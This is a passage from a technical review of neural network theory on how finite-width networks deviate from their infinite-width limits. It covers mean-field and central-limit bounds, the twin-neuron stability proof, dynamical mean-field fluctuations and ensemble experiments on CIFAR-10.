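To keep exp(T)/N below 1, a network needs about 22,000 neurons at T = 10 and about 5 × 10⁸ at T = 20. Making a network a hundred times wider keeps the ratio below 1 for only 4.6 more units of time, regardless of its original width. These figures leave out the constants, which have a large effect. If the exponent is 2T, for example, a network needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ neurons at T = 20 (author's calculation).

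*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) removed the 2018 requirement that N be much larger than the number of parameters per neuron, but its bound still grows exponentially with training time, as e^(KT)/√N for some constant K, if only the incoming weights are trained. If the output weights are also trained, they can grow, and the exponent becomes KT³. In that case, with constants dropped as before, 5 × 10⁸ neurons would be enough only up to about T = 2.7 (author's calculation).

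In 2018, Mei and colleagues did not expect to improve on exponential growth in general, because their setting includes unstable dynamics. For example, displacements of a neuron on a ridge between two valleys grow as e^t. A displacement of 1/√N reaches order one at t = ½ ln N, which is only 4.6 for N = 10,000 (author's calculation). The neuron and its counterpart can then end up in different valleys. However, the bound treats every neuron as if it sat at the most unstable point of the landscape throughout training, which is far too pessimistic if only a few are ever there at once.

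### The dynamical central limit theorem

Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, calculated how the deviation itself evolves. They multiplied the difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs by √N and let N go to infinity. The result, g_t, satisfies

g_t(x) + (1/P) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ Γ_{t,s}(x, xᵢ) g_s(xᵢ) ds = ḡ_t(x)

Here ḡ_t is the resampling error, the rescaled deviation we would get by drawing N fresh neurons from the infinite-width distribution at time t. The integral is the feedback from training. A deviation in the output at time s changes the gradients, and Γ gives the resulting change in the output at time t. With one training point and constant, positive Γ and ḡ, the solution is g_t = ḡe^(−Γt), so training removes the deviation (author's calculation).

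In general Γ changes over time, and the feedback may not be stabilizing. Chen and colleagues gave conditions under which the squared deviation on the training points, averaged over a long time, is no larger than the resampling error. The trained network is then at least as close to the limit as a fresh sample of N neurons would be. This long-run average goes to zero if there is no regularization, the infinite network fits its training data exactly, and the loss falls quickly enough (faster than t⁻⁴ is sufficient).

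Experiments tested the theory on networks of width 128 to 2,048 that learned a target made of two ReLU neurons. With 32 training examples and no regularization, the squared deviation on the training set fell below 10⁻⁸ within 1,000 steps. When the networks were instead trained on the exact expected loss, starting from nonzero output weights, the squared deviation followed the 1/N rule for roughly the first 1,000 steps. After that it fell faster in the narrower networks, where the output weights of neurons not aligned with the target slowly shrank. The leading-order theory therefore eventually failed here too, but harmlessly, because the deviation was shrinking. ReLU also does not satisfy the theorem's smoothness assumptions.

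The theorem takes N to infinity first and then lets t grow, and Chen and colleagues stress that their results are asymptotic. Suppose, for example, that a network's squared deviation were 1/N + e^t/N² (author's calculation). Multiplied by N, it approaches 1 at every fixed t as N grows, so the deviation would show no growth over time in the theorem's limit. But the second term overtakes the first at t = 6.9 when N = 1,000, and at t = 13.8 when N = 1,000,000. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how long a network of a given width will follow the limit.

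### Adding noise

Random noise can prevent errors from accumulating. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, each neuron's parameters θᵢ follow

dθᵢ = −∇V(θᵢ) dt + κ∇log π(θᵢ) dt + √(2κ) dBᵢ

where V is the landscape the neurons create together, κ is the noise strength, and Bᵢ is random motion, independent for each neuron. The reference distribution π, often a Gaussian, keeps the parameters from drifting off to infinity. Minibatch sampling does not provide this kind of noise, because the same batch moves all the neurons.

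With enough regularity, the noisy infinite-width dynamics converges to a single equilibrium from any reasonable start. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially at a rate set by a constant α. In simplified form, the squared error u² of the finite network then obeys d(u²)/dt ≤ −αu² + c/N, so it never exceeds c/(αN) if it starts at zero (author's calculation). Xodarev (2025), in *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, states a similar rate, of order 1/N at all times, for two-layer μP networks, but has to assume the log-Sobolev inequality outside convex settings.

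But α can be tiny. A neuron that needs noise to cross a barrier of height 1 takes a time of order e^(1/κ) to cross it, which is 5 × 10⁸ when κ = 0.05 (author's calculation). Stronger noise would shorten this time but makes the final network worse. In the 2018 analysis, the excess loss from noise is at most of order κ times the number of parameters per neuron, which is roughly the input dimension d, so keeping that bound small requires κ to be well below 1/d. Mei and colleagues' proof therefore suggests a convergence time exponential in d, although some problems converge much faster. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) notes that the log-Sobolev assumption transfers the exponential dependence to the running time.

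### Pairing each neuron with a twin

Glasgow and colleagues asked when a network without added noise can follow the limit for a training time polynomial in d, using a width that is also polynomial in d. The exponential bound already gives a polynomial width when the training time is only of order log d, because e^(log d) = d. Their networks have the form f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with weight vectors that stay on the unit sphere and fixed output weights. The target is an average of "teacher" neurons with the same activation function σ.

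They gave each neuron a twin that starts from the same weights and follows the infinite-width path. The twins never influence one another, so at every moment they are an independent sample from the infinite-width distribution. Let Δᵢ be the difference between neuron i's weights and its twin's. If the average size of Δᵢ is small, the two networks' outputs are close. To first order,

dΔᵢ/dt = AᵢΔᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + εᵢ

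The last term, εᵢ, includes the errors from having only N neurons and P training examples, which are of order 1/√N and 1/√P up to factors of d and logarithms. It also includes terms quadratic in the displacements.

The local Hessian Aᵢ measures how neuron i's velocity changes with its own position. It pulls the neuron and its twin together in a valley and pushes them apart on a ridge. The interaction Hessian Hᵢⱼ measures how a displacement of neuron j changes the velocity of neuron i. On its own, the interaction term cannot make the mean squared displacement grow, because if displaced neurons make the output wrong, the gradients of all the neurons change to correct it.

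Together, the two terms could make the total error grow exponentially, even if no single neuron amplifies it by more than a modest factor. Suppose neuron 1 crosses an unstable region and its displacement grows tenfold. The interaction passes part of this error to neuron 2, which amplifies it again when it crosses its own unstable region, and the same can happen with further neurons.

### The stability condition

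Glasgow and colleagues exclude this relay with a two-part condition on the infinite-width paths. First, if a twin is displaced slightly at time s, the displacement may grow by time t by at most a factor polynomial in d and T, even in the worst case. They call this worst-case factor J_max. Second, the effect of displacing any one neuron, including later amplification, must be at most of order 1/T when averaged over the neurons that are still far from any teacher. An effect this small adds up to only order one even if it acts throughout training, for a time T.

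The averaged condition alone is not quite enough, because the best available bound on the displacement would then grow as e^√(CT) for some constant C. With C = 1 and the other constants dropped, 5 × 10⁸ neurons would be enough up to T = 100 instead of T = 20 (author's calculation), but the required width would still grow faster than any power of T.

The proof therefore also assumes local strong convexity near the teachers, which means that a neuron close to a teacher is pulled toward it with a strength at least proportional to the remaining root-mean-square error. This pull can weaken late in training as the error falls.

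As a measure of total displacement, the mean square behaves well under the interaction, but a few badly displaced neurons can dominate it. The mean absolute displacement avoids this problem but can increase when the interaction corrects an error. For example, suppose a tenth of the neurons have a displacement of 1 and the rest have zero, and the interaction pushes every neuron in the negative direction at a rate equal to the average displacement, 0.1. The displaced neurons move back toward their twins, but the others move away from theirs, so the mean absolute displacement rises from 0.1 at a rate of 0.08 (author's calculation). Glasgow and colleagues added a second term to the mean absolute displacement, one that decreases in such cases.

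Under these conditions and a few technical ones, they proved that a width that is polynomial in d and T is enough. For fixed J_max, the required width grows as T⁶, up to logarithmic factors (author's calculation). Doubling the training time multiplies the required width by 64, whereas under the exp(T)/N bound it squares the required width.

### A single-index target

The worked example is a single-index target with Gaussian inputs, f\*(x) = σ(w\*·x), which depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction w\*. The information exponent k\* is the lowest degree that appears when σ is expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. A higher k\* weakens the initial signal about the hidden direction, which slows training.

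At the start, a typical neuron's overlap α with w\* is only about 1/√d. While it is small, it grows roughly as

dα/dt = α^(k\*−1)

With d = 100 and k\* = 4, the neuron's overlap α takes 49.5 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 1 under this equation, and 37.5 of those pass before it reaches 0.2 (author's calculation). A small displacement in α grows in proportion to α³, so it increases eightfold in that first phase and a thousandfold overall. Grönwall's inequality, applied with the largest growth rate on the path throughout, would allow a factor of more than 10⁶⁴. The difference arises because a neuron that moves slowly is also insensitive to displacements, a property Glasgow and colleagues call self-concordance.

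The averaged condition holds because only a few neurons are in the sensitive phase at once. Neurons start with different overlaps, so they leave the slow phase at times spread roughly evenly over training.

For k\* of at least 4, Glasgow and colleagues proved that the infinite network reaches a root-mean-square error δ in a time of order d^((k\*−2)/2) δ^(−(k\*−1)) or less, and that d^(13k\*) neurons and d^(11k\*) training examples are enough for a finite network to follow it there. For d = 100 and fixed δ, leaving out constants (author's calculation):

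| Information exponent k\* | Training time | Growth of a displacement | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10² | 10³ | 10¹⁰⁴ |
| 6 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10¹⁵⁶ |
| 8 | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 10²⁰⁸ |

Harder targets take longer to learn, and the guarantee requires more width for longer training. Greater accuracy also takes longer to reach. When k\* = 4, halving δ multiplies the bound on training time by eight.

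Nobody could build networks this wide. For k\* = 4, where T is of order d, the older estimate exp(T) is smaller than d⁵² until d reaches about 300, and by then both exceed 10¹²⁸ (author's calculation). The theorem matters because it shows that exponential growth is avoidable for a whole class of problems, but its exponents don't help in choosing a width.

The proof leaves out the case k\* = 2, even though it is easier. In this case, all the neurons leave the slow phase at about the same time, so the averaged condition fails. Glasgow and colleagues expect that a refined version of the condition could cover it.

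### Simulations

To test practical widths, Glasgow and colleagues trained networks with between 4,096 and 32,768 neurons and compared them with a 65,536-neuron network, which they used as a stand-in for the infinite network. Each smaller network started with a subset of the reference network's neurons and trained on the same data, so each of its neurons had an approximate counterpart in the reference network. They tried six targets with 32 or 64 input dimensions, most of which broke at least one assumption of the theorem. In one, the teachers filled a circle instead of being at separate points. Another used an activation function that did not match the target.

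They looked for a target on which propagation of chaos fails and did not find one. On all six targets, the squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/N. It also shrank almost steadily during training, even though the individual neurons kept drifting away from their twins at a roughly constant rate.

These results suggest that the proven widths are far larger than necessary. But the simulations did not systematically vary d or the training time, so they can't confirm how the required width grows with either. The networks were also very wide for such small inputs. In 2023, experiments on real tasks examined the separate question of how narrow a network can be before it falls behind.

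### Which assumptions real networks break

Real deep networks break most of the theorem's assumptions. They have many layers and usually train all of them, while the theorem covers one hidden layer with fixed output weights. The theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and a target made of a few teacher neurons in a symmetric arrangement. Real data rarely come from a small network of the same kind, and a language model's loss never gets close to zero.

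Some of these assumptions may not be necessary. Glasgow and colleagues think the symmetry requirement comes from their method of proof, and they saw no failures when they dropped it. They are unsure whether the averaged stability condition is necessary, but they think the worst-case amplification must be polynomial for nearly all neurons.

The assumption that the weights stay on a sphere is harder to drop. Glasgow and colleagues argue that if the weights can grow and the activation function scales with its input, an infinite network can learn a single-index target from extremely rare neurons that start well aligned with it. These neurons grow until they dominate the output. For k\* = 4 and d = 10,000, this takes a time of order 100, compared with 10,000 for a network of polynomial width. But only about one neuron in 10⁴³ starts with enough overlap (author's calculation, constants left out),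 so no real network would contain one. The infinite network would therefore learn the target when practical networks had barely begun learning it. The same can happen if the output weights are trained without a limit on their size, as they are in most real networks.

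## Fluctuations in deep networks that learn features, 2022 to 2023

Each hidden neuron in a two-layer network has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so theorists can treat it as a particle. In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of neurons, so this approach does not apply directly. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), Bordelon and Pehlevan followed averages over neurons instead. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), comes from the physics of large systems with random interactions. It describes training using a few kernels and the behavior of one typical neuron in each layer. In 2023 they extended it from infinite to finite width.

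The 1/N expansions around the kernel limit are accurate only if features change little during training. DMFT already includes feature learning at infinite width, for any value of the richness parameter γ, so its finite-width extension is accurate as long as finite-width fluctuations are small.

### One typical neuron per layer

Let hⱼ(x, t) be the input to neuron j of some layer when the network processes example x at training time t. The layer's feature kernel is

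Φ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ(x, t)) φ(hⱼ(x′, s))

and it measures how similar the layer's activations are for two examples at two times. The gradient kernel G is the same kind of average over the backward signals gⱼ, which measure how strongly the output depends on each neuron's input. Multiplying each layer's Φ by the next layer's G and adding up the products gives the tangent kernel. Φ and G are therefore enough to work out how the predictions change.

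At infinite width these kernels are deterministic, and the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from a single random process. The input to each neuron has two parts. The first comes through the initial weights and is Gaussian, with the previous layer's feature kernel as its covariance. The second is γ times the accumulated effect of training, which depends on the kernels and on the training errors so far.

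The second part also includes feedback. The same initial weights carry signals forward to a neuron and gradients back from it, so the neuron's past affects what it later receives. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) explains why such feedback does not vanish in the limit, using a simpler system. If we add one unit to N randomly connected units, it disturbs each of the others by about 1/√N, but the N disturbances return through the same connections and add up to an effect of order one. A common approximation ignores this feedback by treating the forward and backward weights as independent. In the 2022 experiments, this approximation worked for lazy networks and early in training but failed for rich networks later in training.

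The kernels determine how the typical neuron behaves but are themselves averages over typical neurons, so Bordelon and Pehlevan must solve for both together. They start with the lazy kernels as a guess, simulate many typical neurons, average over them to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

They compared the solution with tanh networks that had three hidden layers and were trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. At widths of about 500 and above, the networks' kernels matched the theory almost perfectly. In narrower networks, the feature kernels were noisiest in the later layers and the gradient kernels in the earlier ones, because noise builds up as signals travel forward and as gradients travel back. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale, so a kernel that is uniformly 10 percent too small would still get a perfect score even though it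 slows training by 10 percent.

### The probability of a deviation

For finite networks, we need to know how far the order parameters stray from these values. Let q be the list of all of them: every kernel and prediction at every training time. Bordelon and Pehlevan start from the result that, across initializations of a width-N network, the probability density of q is proportional to

exp(N S(q))

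where S, called the action, does not grow with N. When N is large, nearly all the probability lies close to the point where the derivatives of S are zero. This is the saddle point, and it is the infinite-width solution.

For a single kernel value q with S(q) = −(q − 1)²/2 (author's calculation), the infinite-width value is 1. A value of 1.1 is 0.61 times as likely as a value of 1 at N = 100, but only about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely at N = 10,000.

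The second derivatives of S at the saddle point determine how sharp the peak is. To leading order, the order parameters have a Gaussian distribution around the infinite-width solution with covariance Σ/N, where Σ is minus the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Physicists call Σ the propagator. The third derivatives make the peak lopsided, which shifts the average order parameters from the infinite-width solution by an amount of order 1/N.

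The random spread causes finite-width variance, and the shift in the average causes finite-width bias. Both change the squared loss by order 1/N. The derivation is at the level of rigor usual in physics, and Bordelon and Pehlevan note that a formal proof would need additional assumptions.

### Noise sources and sensitivities

For the kernels and predictions, the covariance has the form

Σ = D⁻¹ κ D⁻ᵀ

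where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹. The matrix κ contains the sources of noise. It gives the variance each kernel would have if its N neurons were independent draws from the infinite-width process, much like the resampling error that Chen and colleagues calculated for two-layer networks. The matrix D (not the depth here) contains the sensitivities, which describe how a deviation in one order parameter affects the others.

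The formula can be derived as follows (author's calculation). Let δ be the list of deviations from the infinite-width solution and ε the fresh noise, with covariance κ/N. Each deviation is the sum of its own fresh noise and the contributions of the other deviations, so δ = ε + Mδ for some matrix M of sensitivities. Rearranging gives δ = D⁻¹ε, with D = I − M, so δ has covariance D⁻¹κD⁻ᵀ/N.

Before training, noise only accumulates from layer to layer, so it grows with depth divided by width, as Hanin and Nica found. Training adds a feedback loop in which a deviation in the tangent kernel changes the errors, the errors change how the features move, and the features change the kernel. The 2022 paper sketched a finite-width expansion but left the prediction errors out of q. This makes no difference at infinite width, where the kernels determine the errors exactly. At finite width the errors fluctuate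 too, and Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the equations are incomplete without them when the network learns features.

### One eigenmode with a fixed kernel

The loop disappears in lazy training, because the kernel is random but doesn't change. Suppose there is only one eigenmode, with a target of size y and an eigenvalue of λ at infinite width. In a finite network the eigenvalue is λ + ε, where ε has variance κ/N. The remaining error is then

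Δ(t) = y e^(−(λ+ε)t) ≈ y e^(−λt) (1 − εt)

if εt is small. Its variance across initializations is therefore

κ y² t² e^(−2λt) / N

which starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/λ, and then falls back toward zero. Judged by this variance, finite networks agree better and better with the infinite one late in training. But the infinite network's error is shrinking as well. Dividing the standard deviation by that error, y e^(−λt), leaves t√(κ/N), which keeps growing.

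For example, take a linear network with one hidden layer that learns a single example by training only its output weights. Its kernel is the average of N squared Gaussian numbers, so λ = 1 and κ = 2. This case is simple enough to solve exactly. With N = 100 and y = 1 (author's calculation):

| Time t | Error at infinite width | Standard deviation, leading order | Relative to the error, leading order | Relative to the error, exact |
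|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.052 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 42% | 45% |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 99% | 167% |

A deviation of 0.0009 at t = 7 would be invisible on an ordinary plot of the error, but the networks would be clearly spread out on a logarithmic plot. The leading-order formula assumes that εt is small, so it also becomes inaccurate at about the time the relative deviation gets large.

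The average error changes too. To order 1/N, the average over networks is

y e^(−λt) [1 + (κt²/2 − K₁t)/N]

where K₁/N is the amount by which the average finite-width kernel exceeds λ. If K₁ is positive, narrow networks learn faster at first, and their expected squared error stays below the infinite network's until t = K₁/κ. After that it is higher. If K₁ is zero or negative, narrow networks are worse throughout. Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect that K₁ is usually negative, because finite width tends to shrink the feature kernels as signals pass through the layers.

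In the linear example K₁ is zero, and the excess squared error is 2κy²t²e^(−2λt)/N. Half of this excess is variance and half is bias (author's calculation). Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks would therefore remove only the variance half.

Real data have many eigenmodes, and kernel noise mixes them, which can create slow errors even when the target is quick to learn. Suppose the target lies entirely in a mode with eigenvalue 1, and a second mode has eigenvalue 0.01 (author's calculation). An infinitely wide network never makes an error in the second mode. In the linear network with N = 100, the kernel has a random entry of typical size 0.01 that connects the two modes and moves some of the error from the first to the second. By t = 7, the error in the second mode is typically about 0.009, ten times the error that remains in the first mode at infinite width. It then takes another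 100 units of time to fall by a factor of e.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the lazy theory on 500 two-layer ReLU networks of width 100, trained on ten random examples with γ = 0.05. The theory predicted the variance in each eigenmode well. The gaps between eigenvalues and the noise connecting the modes also affect this variance, so the modes with the largest variance were not simply those with the smallest eigenvalues or the largest share of the target.

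### How feature learning reduces noise in two-layer networks

With larger γ, the kernel changes in response to the errors. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256 on a single example and measured their predictions on that example and on a related test input. The variance of the training error peaked and then went to zero as the networks fitted the example. Richer training (larger γ) made the peak earlier and lower. The kernel's variance rose briefly and then fell. The variance of the test prediction rose to a plateau that was lower for richer networks.

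The noise falls in rich networks because of a feedback loop between the kernel and the error, even though the noise source term κ increases with γ. A network that starts with too small a kernel learns slowly, so its error stays large for longer, and a large error makes the kernel grow.

We can calculate the size of the effect for a two-layer linear network with one training example (author's calculation). At any width, gradient descent in small steps keeps K² − 4γ²f² constant, where K is the tangent kernel and f is the prediction. At infinite width, K starts at 2 and f at 0, so K = 2√(1 + γ²y²) once the network has fitted the target y. If a finite network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width value by a small percentage, its final kernel differs by that percentage divided by 1 + γ²y². At N = 100, the initial deviation is typically 10 percent. With y = 1, training reduces it to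 5 percent for γ = 1 and to 1 percent for γ = 3. In the lazy limit, it stays at 10 percent.

This effect gives μP a second advantage over the NTK parameterization when comparing widths. μP keeps the amount of feature learning the same at each width, and it also lets training correct some of the random variation in the initial kernel.

### More examples and more input dimensions

Another source of error does not appear when a network is trained on a single example. Bordelon and Pehlevan next trained two-layer linear networks on P examples of whitened data, meaning that the input vectors were all perpendicular and of equal length. They kept the total size of the target fixed as P increased.

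The training error is now a vector of P numbers. At infinite width it always points along the target vector and shrinks. In a finite network, kernel noise also pushes it into the P − 1 perpendicular directions. Each direction receives a variance of order 1/N, so together they contribute order P/N, while the bias stays at order 1/N. With more examples, the excess loss therefore grows and consists increasingly of variance, which an ensemble can remove.

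Suppose the variance in each perpendicular direction is 0.5/N at some point in training, and N = 1,000. The total variance across these directions is then 0.0045 with 10 examples and 0.25 with 500, compared with a squared target of 1 (author's calculation).

Online training of the same kind of network leads to the same equations. With Gaussian inputs and a linear target, the number of input dimensions d replaces P, and the test loss has a variance of order d/N. This calculation uses the exact gradient over the data distribution, so it leaves out the noise that minibatches add.

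Richer training reduced the variance in these cases too, and the leading-order theory remained accurate at larger ratios of d to N. But the theory failed once P or d was close to N. The next terms in the expansion are of order (P/N)², (P/N)³ and so on, which are not small when P/N is near 1.

The kernel's eigenvalues show what goes wrong. Consider the initial feature kernel of a linear network with 1,000 neurons on P whitened examples. Every entry is within a few percent of its infinite-width value, whatever P is. At infinite width all the eigenvalues are 1. At finite width, a standard result on random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law, says that they spread out between about (1 − √(P/N))² and (1 + √(P/N))². With N = 1,000 (author's calculation):

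| Examples P | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4 |

Individual entries are equally accurate in all three rows, but small errors in a million entries add up. The smallest eigenvalues set the speed of the slowest modes, so training that depends on this kernel goes wrong in its later stages.

In the 2024 journal version of the paper, Bordelon and Pehlevan connect this problem to long training. They concluded from their later work on larger datasets that finite-width effects after long training are non-perturbative in N, meaning that an expansion in powers of 1/N does not capture them. A theory of these effects cannot assume that each kernel entry is close to its infinite-width value. One approach is to let the amount of data grow in proportion to the width, as they do for deep linear networks in their 2026 review.

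The counts of P and d apply to whitened data, in which every direction is equally important. Images and text are far from whitened, so the ratio P/N alone isn't enough to judge whether a real network is wide enough.

### Deeper networks

In networks with more than one hidden layer, the calculation needs kernels at pairs of different times, and the number of sensitivities grows quickly. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore worked out the full covariance for a depth-4 linear network trained on one example, where the averages have exact formulas.

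Feature learning had mixed effects in this network. Larger γ raised the peaks in the variance of the training error, the opposite of the two-layer result. It also widened the gap in noise between the layers, making the later feature kernels much noisier than the earlier ones. But the kernels grew even more than their noise did, so at the end of training, the variance of the tangent kernel divided by its squared mean was lower for richer networks. Whether rich training brings a deep network closer to its limit therefore depends on when we measure and on whether we measure the error or the relative accuracy of the kernel.

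Some architectures limit how much depth amplifies noise. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. According to the 2024 journal version, if these additions shrink appropriately with depth, the covariance Σ approaches a finite limit as the number of layers grows.

### Large learning rates

All of these calculations assume that gradient descent takes very small steps. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies the error along a mode by 1 − ηK, where K is the mode's eigenvalue. If K is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error grows and switches sign at each step. Researchers have observed that K often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Small differences between networks may grow quickly there.

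Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this in a two-layer linear network with one training example and a target of 1. At infinite width, each step changes the kernel by

4ηγ²fΔ + η²γ²Δ²K

where f is the prediction and Δ = 1 − f is the error. As long as f is between 0 and 1, both terms are positive and the kernel grows. If f overshoots the target, Δ becomes negative and the first term reduces the kernel, which restores stability.

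With small steps, the kernel would end at 2√(1 + γ²). For η = 0.1, the ceiling 2/η is 20. A network with γ = 3 would end below it, at 6.3, while a network with γ = 20 would hit the ceiling before reaching 40 (author's calculation).

In ensembles of networks of width 500, the average kernel followed the infinite-width equations, including the oscillations around 2/η. The variance between networks decreased during training and kept decreasing after the kernel reached the edge of stability, plausibly because the edge depends only on the learning rate, so networks with different initial kernels end up at the same value. The result shows that this kind of instability need not make narrow networks unreliable. However, it comes from a linear network trained on a single example, where only one mode can become unstable.

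### Training speed on CIFAR-10

For a more realistic case, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks of depth 6 on CIFAR-10 in μP with γ = 0.2, using an ensemble of eight networks at each width.

Narrower networks did worse on both training and test images, and the gap remained after averaging eight networks. This averaging leaves an eighth of the variance, so the remaining gap slightly overstates the bias. But the narrow ensembles also learned more slowly, which suggests that the average network had changed as well as the spread around it.

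The wider networks trained faster, so at a given training step they had higher variance relative to the ensemble's loss. When Bordelon and Pehlevan compared networks at equal training performance, the wider ones consistently had lower variance.

They then fitted each ensemble's training loss with a single exponential,

L ≈ C e^(−R_N t)

where R_N is the rate of learning at width N. For large N, the rate fell along a straight line when plotted against 1/N, as a leading-order correction predicts. Below about N = 100 it bent away from the line, and a term in 1/N² became important. In a smaller test with only 64 training images, the straight line fitted well throughout. Bordelon and Pehlevan take this as evidence that more data makes the higher-order terms matter, in keeping with the P/N results.

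An ensemble of narrow networks can learn more slowly for two reasons. First, the average kernel may be smaller at finite width. Second, the kernel and the error are negatively correlated across networks. Networks with large kernels reduce their error quickly, so most of the remaining error is in networks with small kernels, which reduce it slowly. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the CIFAR-10 slowdown mainly to the average kernel, but they did not calculate the correction for these networks, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

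Expanding the error's decay rate in powers of 1/N works better over long times than expanding the error itself. Suppose the rate is 0.95 in a narrow network and 1 in an infinite one (author's calculation). The rates always differ by 0.05, but the ratio of the errors grows as e^(0.05t), which to first order is 1 + 0.05t. The true ratio and this approximation are 1.65 and 1.5 at t = 10, which is tolerable, but 7.4 and 3 at t = 40.

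When Bordelon and Pehlevan rescaled time by R_N, the ensembles' training loss curves coincided. An experimenter could therefore predict a wide ensemble's training loss by speeding up a narrow one's curve. For example, if ensembles of width 200 and 400 have rates of 0.90 and 0.95, extrapolating linearly in 1/N gives a rate of 1 at infinite width (author's calculation).

The method needs widths above the bend and assumes that one exponential describes the loss. If the loss comes from many modes with very different speeds, no single rate will describe it late in training. Even after rescaling, ensembles of different widths differed in how well their average kernel aligned with the test labels, so the networks could reach the same training loss with somewhat different features.

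Bordelon and Pehlevan also varied γ at a fixed width of 64, with ten networks for each value. Richer networks had lower variance throughout training, as in the two-layer theory. Accuracy hardly changed over the range they tried, although the final kernels were clearly different.

### What the calculation costs

In principle, the theory gives the leading fluctuations of any such network at any time, but the calculation is feasible only for small datasets and short training runs. With P examples and T time steps, each kernel is a PT × PT table, and solving for the infinite-width kernels takes time of order P³T³. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that this takes less computation than training a network of width N only if N is much larger than PT.

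Fluctuations take far more memory and computation to calculate. The matrix of second derivatives has an entry for every pair of kernel entries, so for a general deep network its size grows as T⁴P⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the storage by 16. In general, a computer has to store and invert the whole matrix. For ten examples and 100 steps, that is about 10¹² numbers, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, it is about 6 × 10³⁰ numbers (author's calculation). Two-layer networks require less because they need kernels only at equal times, and deep linear networks have exact formulas on whitened data.

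## The 2023 experiments: where narrow networks fall behind

By 2022, most of the experimental evidence suggested that narrow networks perform worse than wide ones because of finite-width variance, so averaging the outputs of several narrow networks should close the gap. In 2023, Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of feature-learning networks trained on large datasets and found that most of the gap remained.

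### The evidence for variance

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), Geiger, Jacot and colleagues trained fully connected networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images and up to two million steps. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could only just fit their training data, then fell slowly as width increased. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, test error was almost flat beyond the peak. Extra width therefore seemed to help mainly by making the networks differ less from one another.

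Their explanation extends the 1/√N argument from squared loss to classification. Random variation in the initial kernel carries over to the trained outputs and shifts the boundary between the two classes. If the average boundary is close to the best one, the excess error grows as the square of this shift, so it is of order 1/N. They also fitted the exponent freely, using the number of parameters, which grows as N². Converted to width, their fit has the excess error that averaging removed falling as N^(−0.84) (author's calculation). They attributed such differences from the predicted exponent to higher-order terms.

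More surprisingly, ensembles of 20 narrow convolutional networks reached 80.5 to 80.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best single networks, with 1,280 channels, reached about 77.5 percent. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels reached 67 to 72 percent. At width 64, an ensemble of 20 has about a twentieth as many hidden weights as one network of width 1,280 (author's calculation). The narrow networks therefore had a finite-width bias that lowered their error, like the pooled convolutional networks of 2020. The learning rate was proportional to 1/N, which makes wider networks lazier. Geiger and colleagues suggested that the narrow networks benefited from changes in their kernels during training.

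*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) described two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, where the dataset is fixed and the width is far larger than the number of examples, the excess loss is proportional to 1/N, whatever the data and architecture. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with about 100 training examples by computing the infinite-width loss and subtracting it from the loss of each finite network. In the resolution-limited regime, where data are plentiful and the model is too small to capture all their detail, the exponent depends on the data and is typically between 0 and 1. They considered this second regime closer to how people train real networks, so the 1/N law was best established in the regime less relevant to practice.

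In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials, using 20 random datasets and 20 initializations for each setting. Given enough examples, every finite network did worse than the infinite-width kernel, and averaging 20 networks removed most of the gap. Variance accounted for half of the error once the number of examples P reached a threshold proportional to √N, where N is the width. Stronger feature learning raised this threshold. In this task the infinite-width error falls as 1/P² and the variance is of order 1/N, so the two are equal at about 32 examples for N = 1,000 (author's calculation, constants left out). If the infinite-width error fell only as 1/√P, the same network would need about a million examples to reach that point.

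Atanasov and colleagues got a lower error when they averaged the networks' final kernels and fitted the data with the averaged kernel than when they averaged the networks' outputs, especially for lazy networks.

Averaging does work in random-feature models, in which the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights are trained. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) shows that an infinite ensemble of such models is equivalent to a single infinitely wide one, provided that each has more features than it needs to fit the data. This equivalence applies to fully trained models. Partway through training, random kernels can also cause a finite-width bias, as in the earlier single-eigenmode example. Online training on a hard task never reaches the fully trained state, so the earlier results, from fixed datasets, were a poor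 guide to it.

### Comparing networks that differ only in width

Vyas and colleagues trained networks of several widths in μP, mostly online. They used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with residual connections, on two image datasets, and transformers on two text datasets. The table gives the width at which the loss curves nearly matched those of wider networks.

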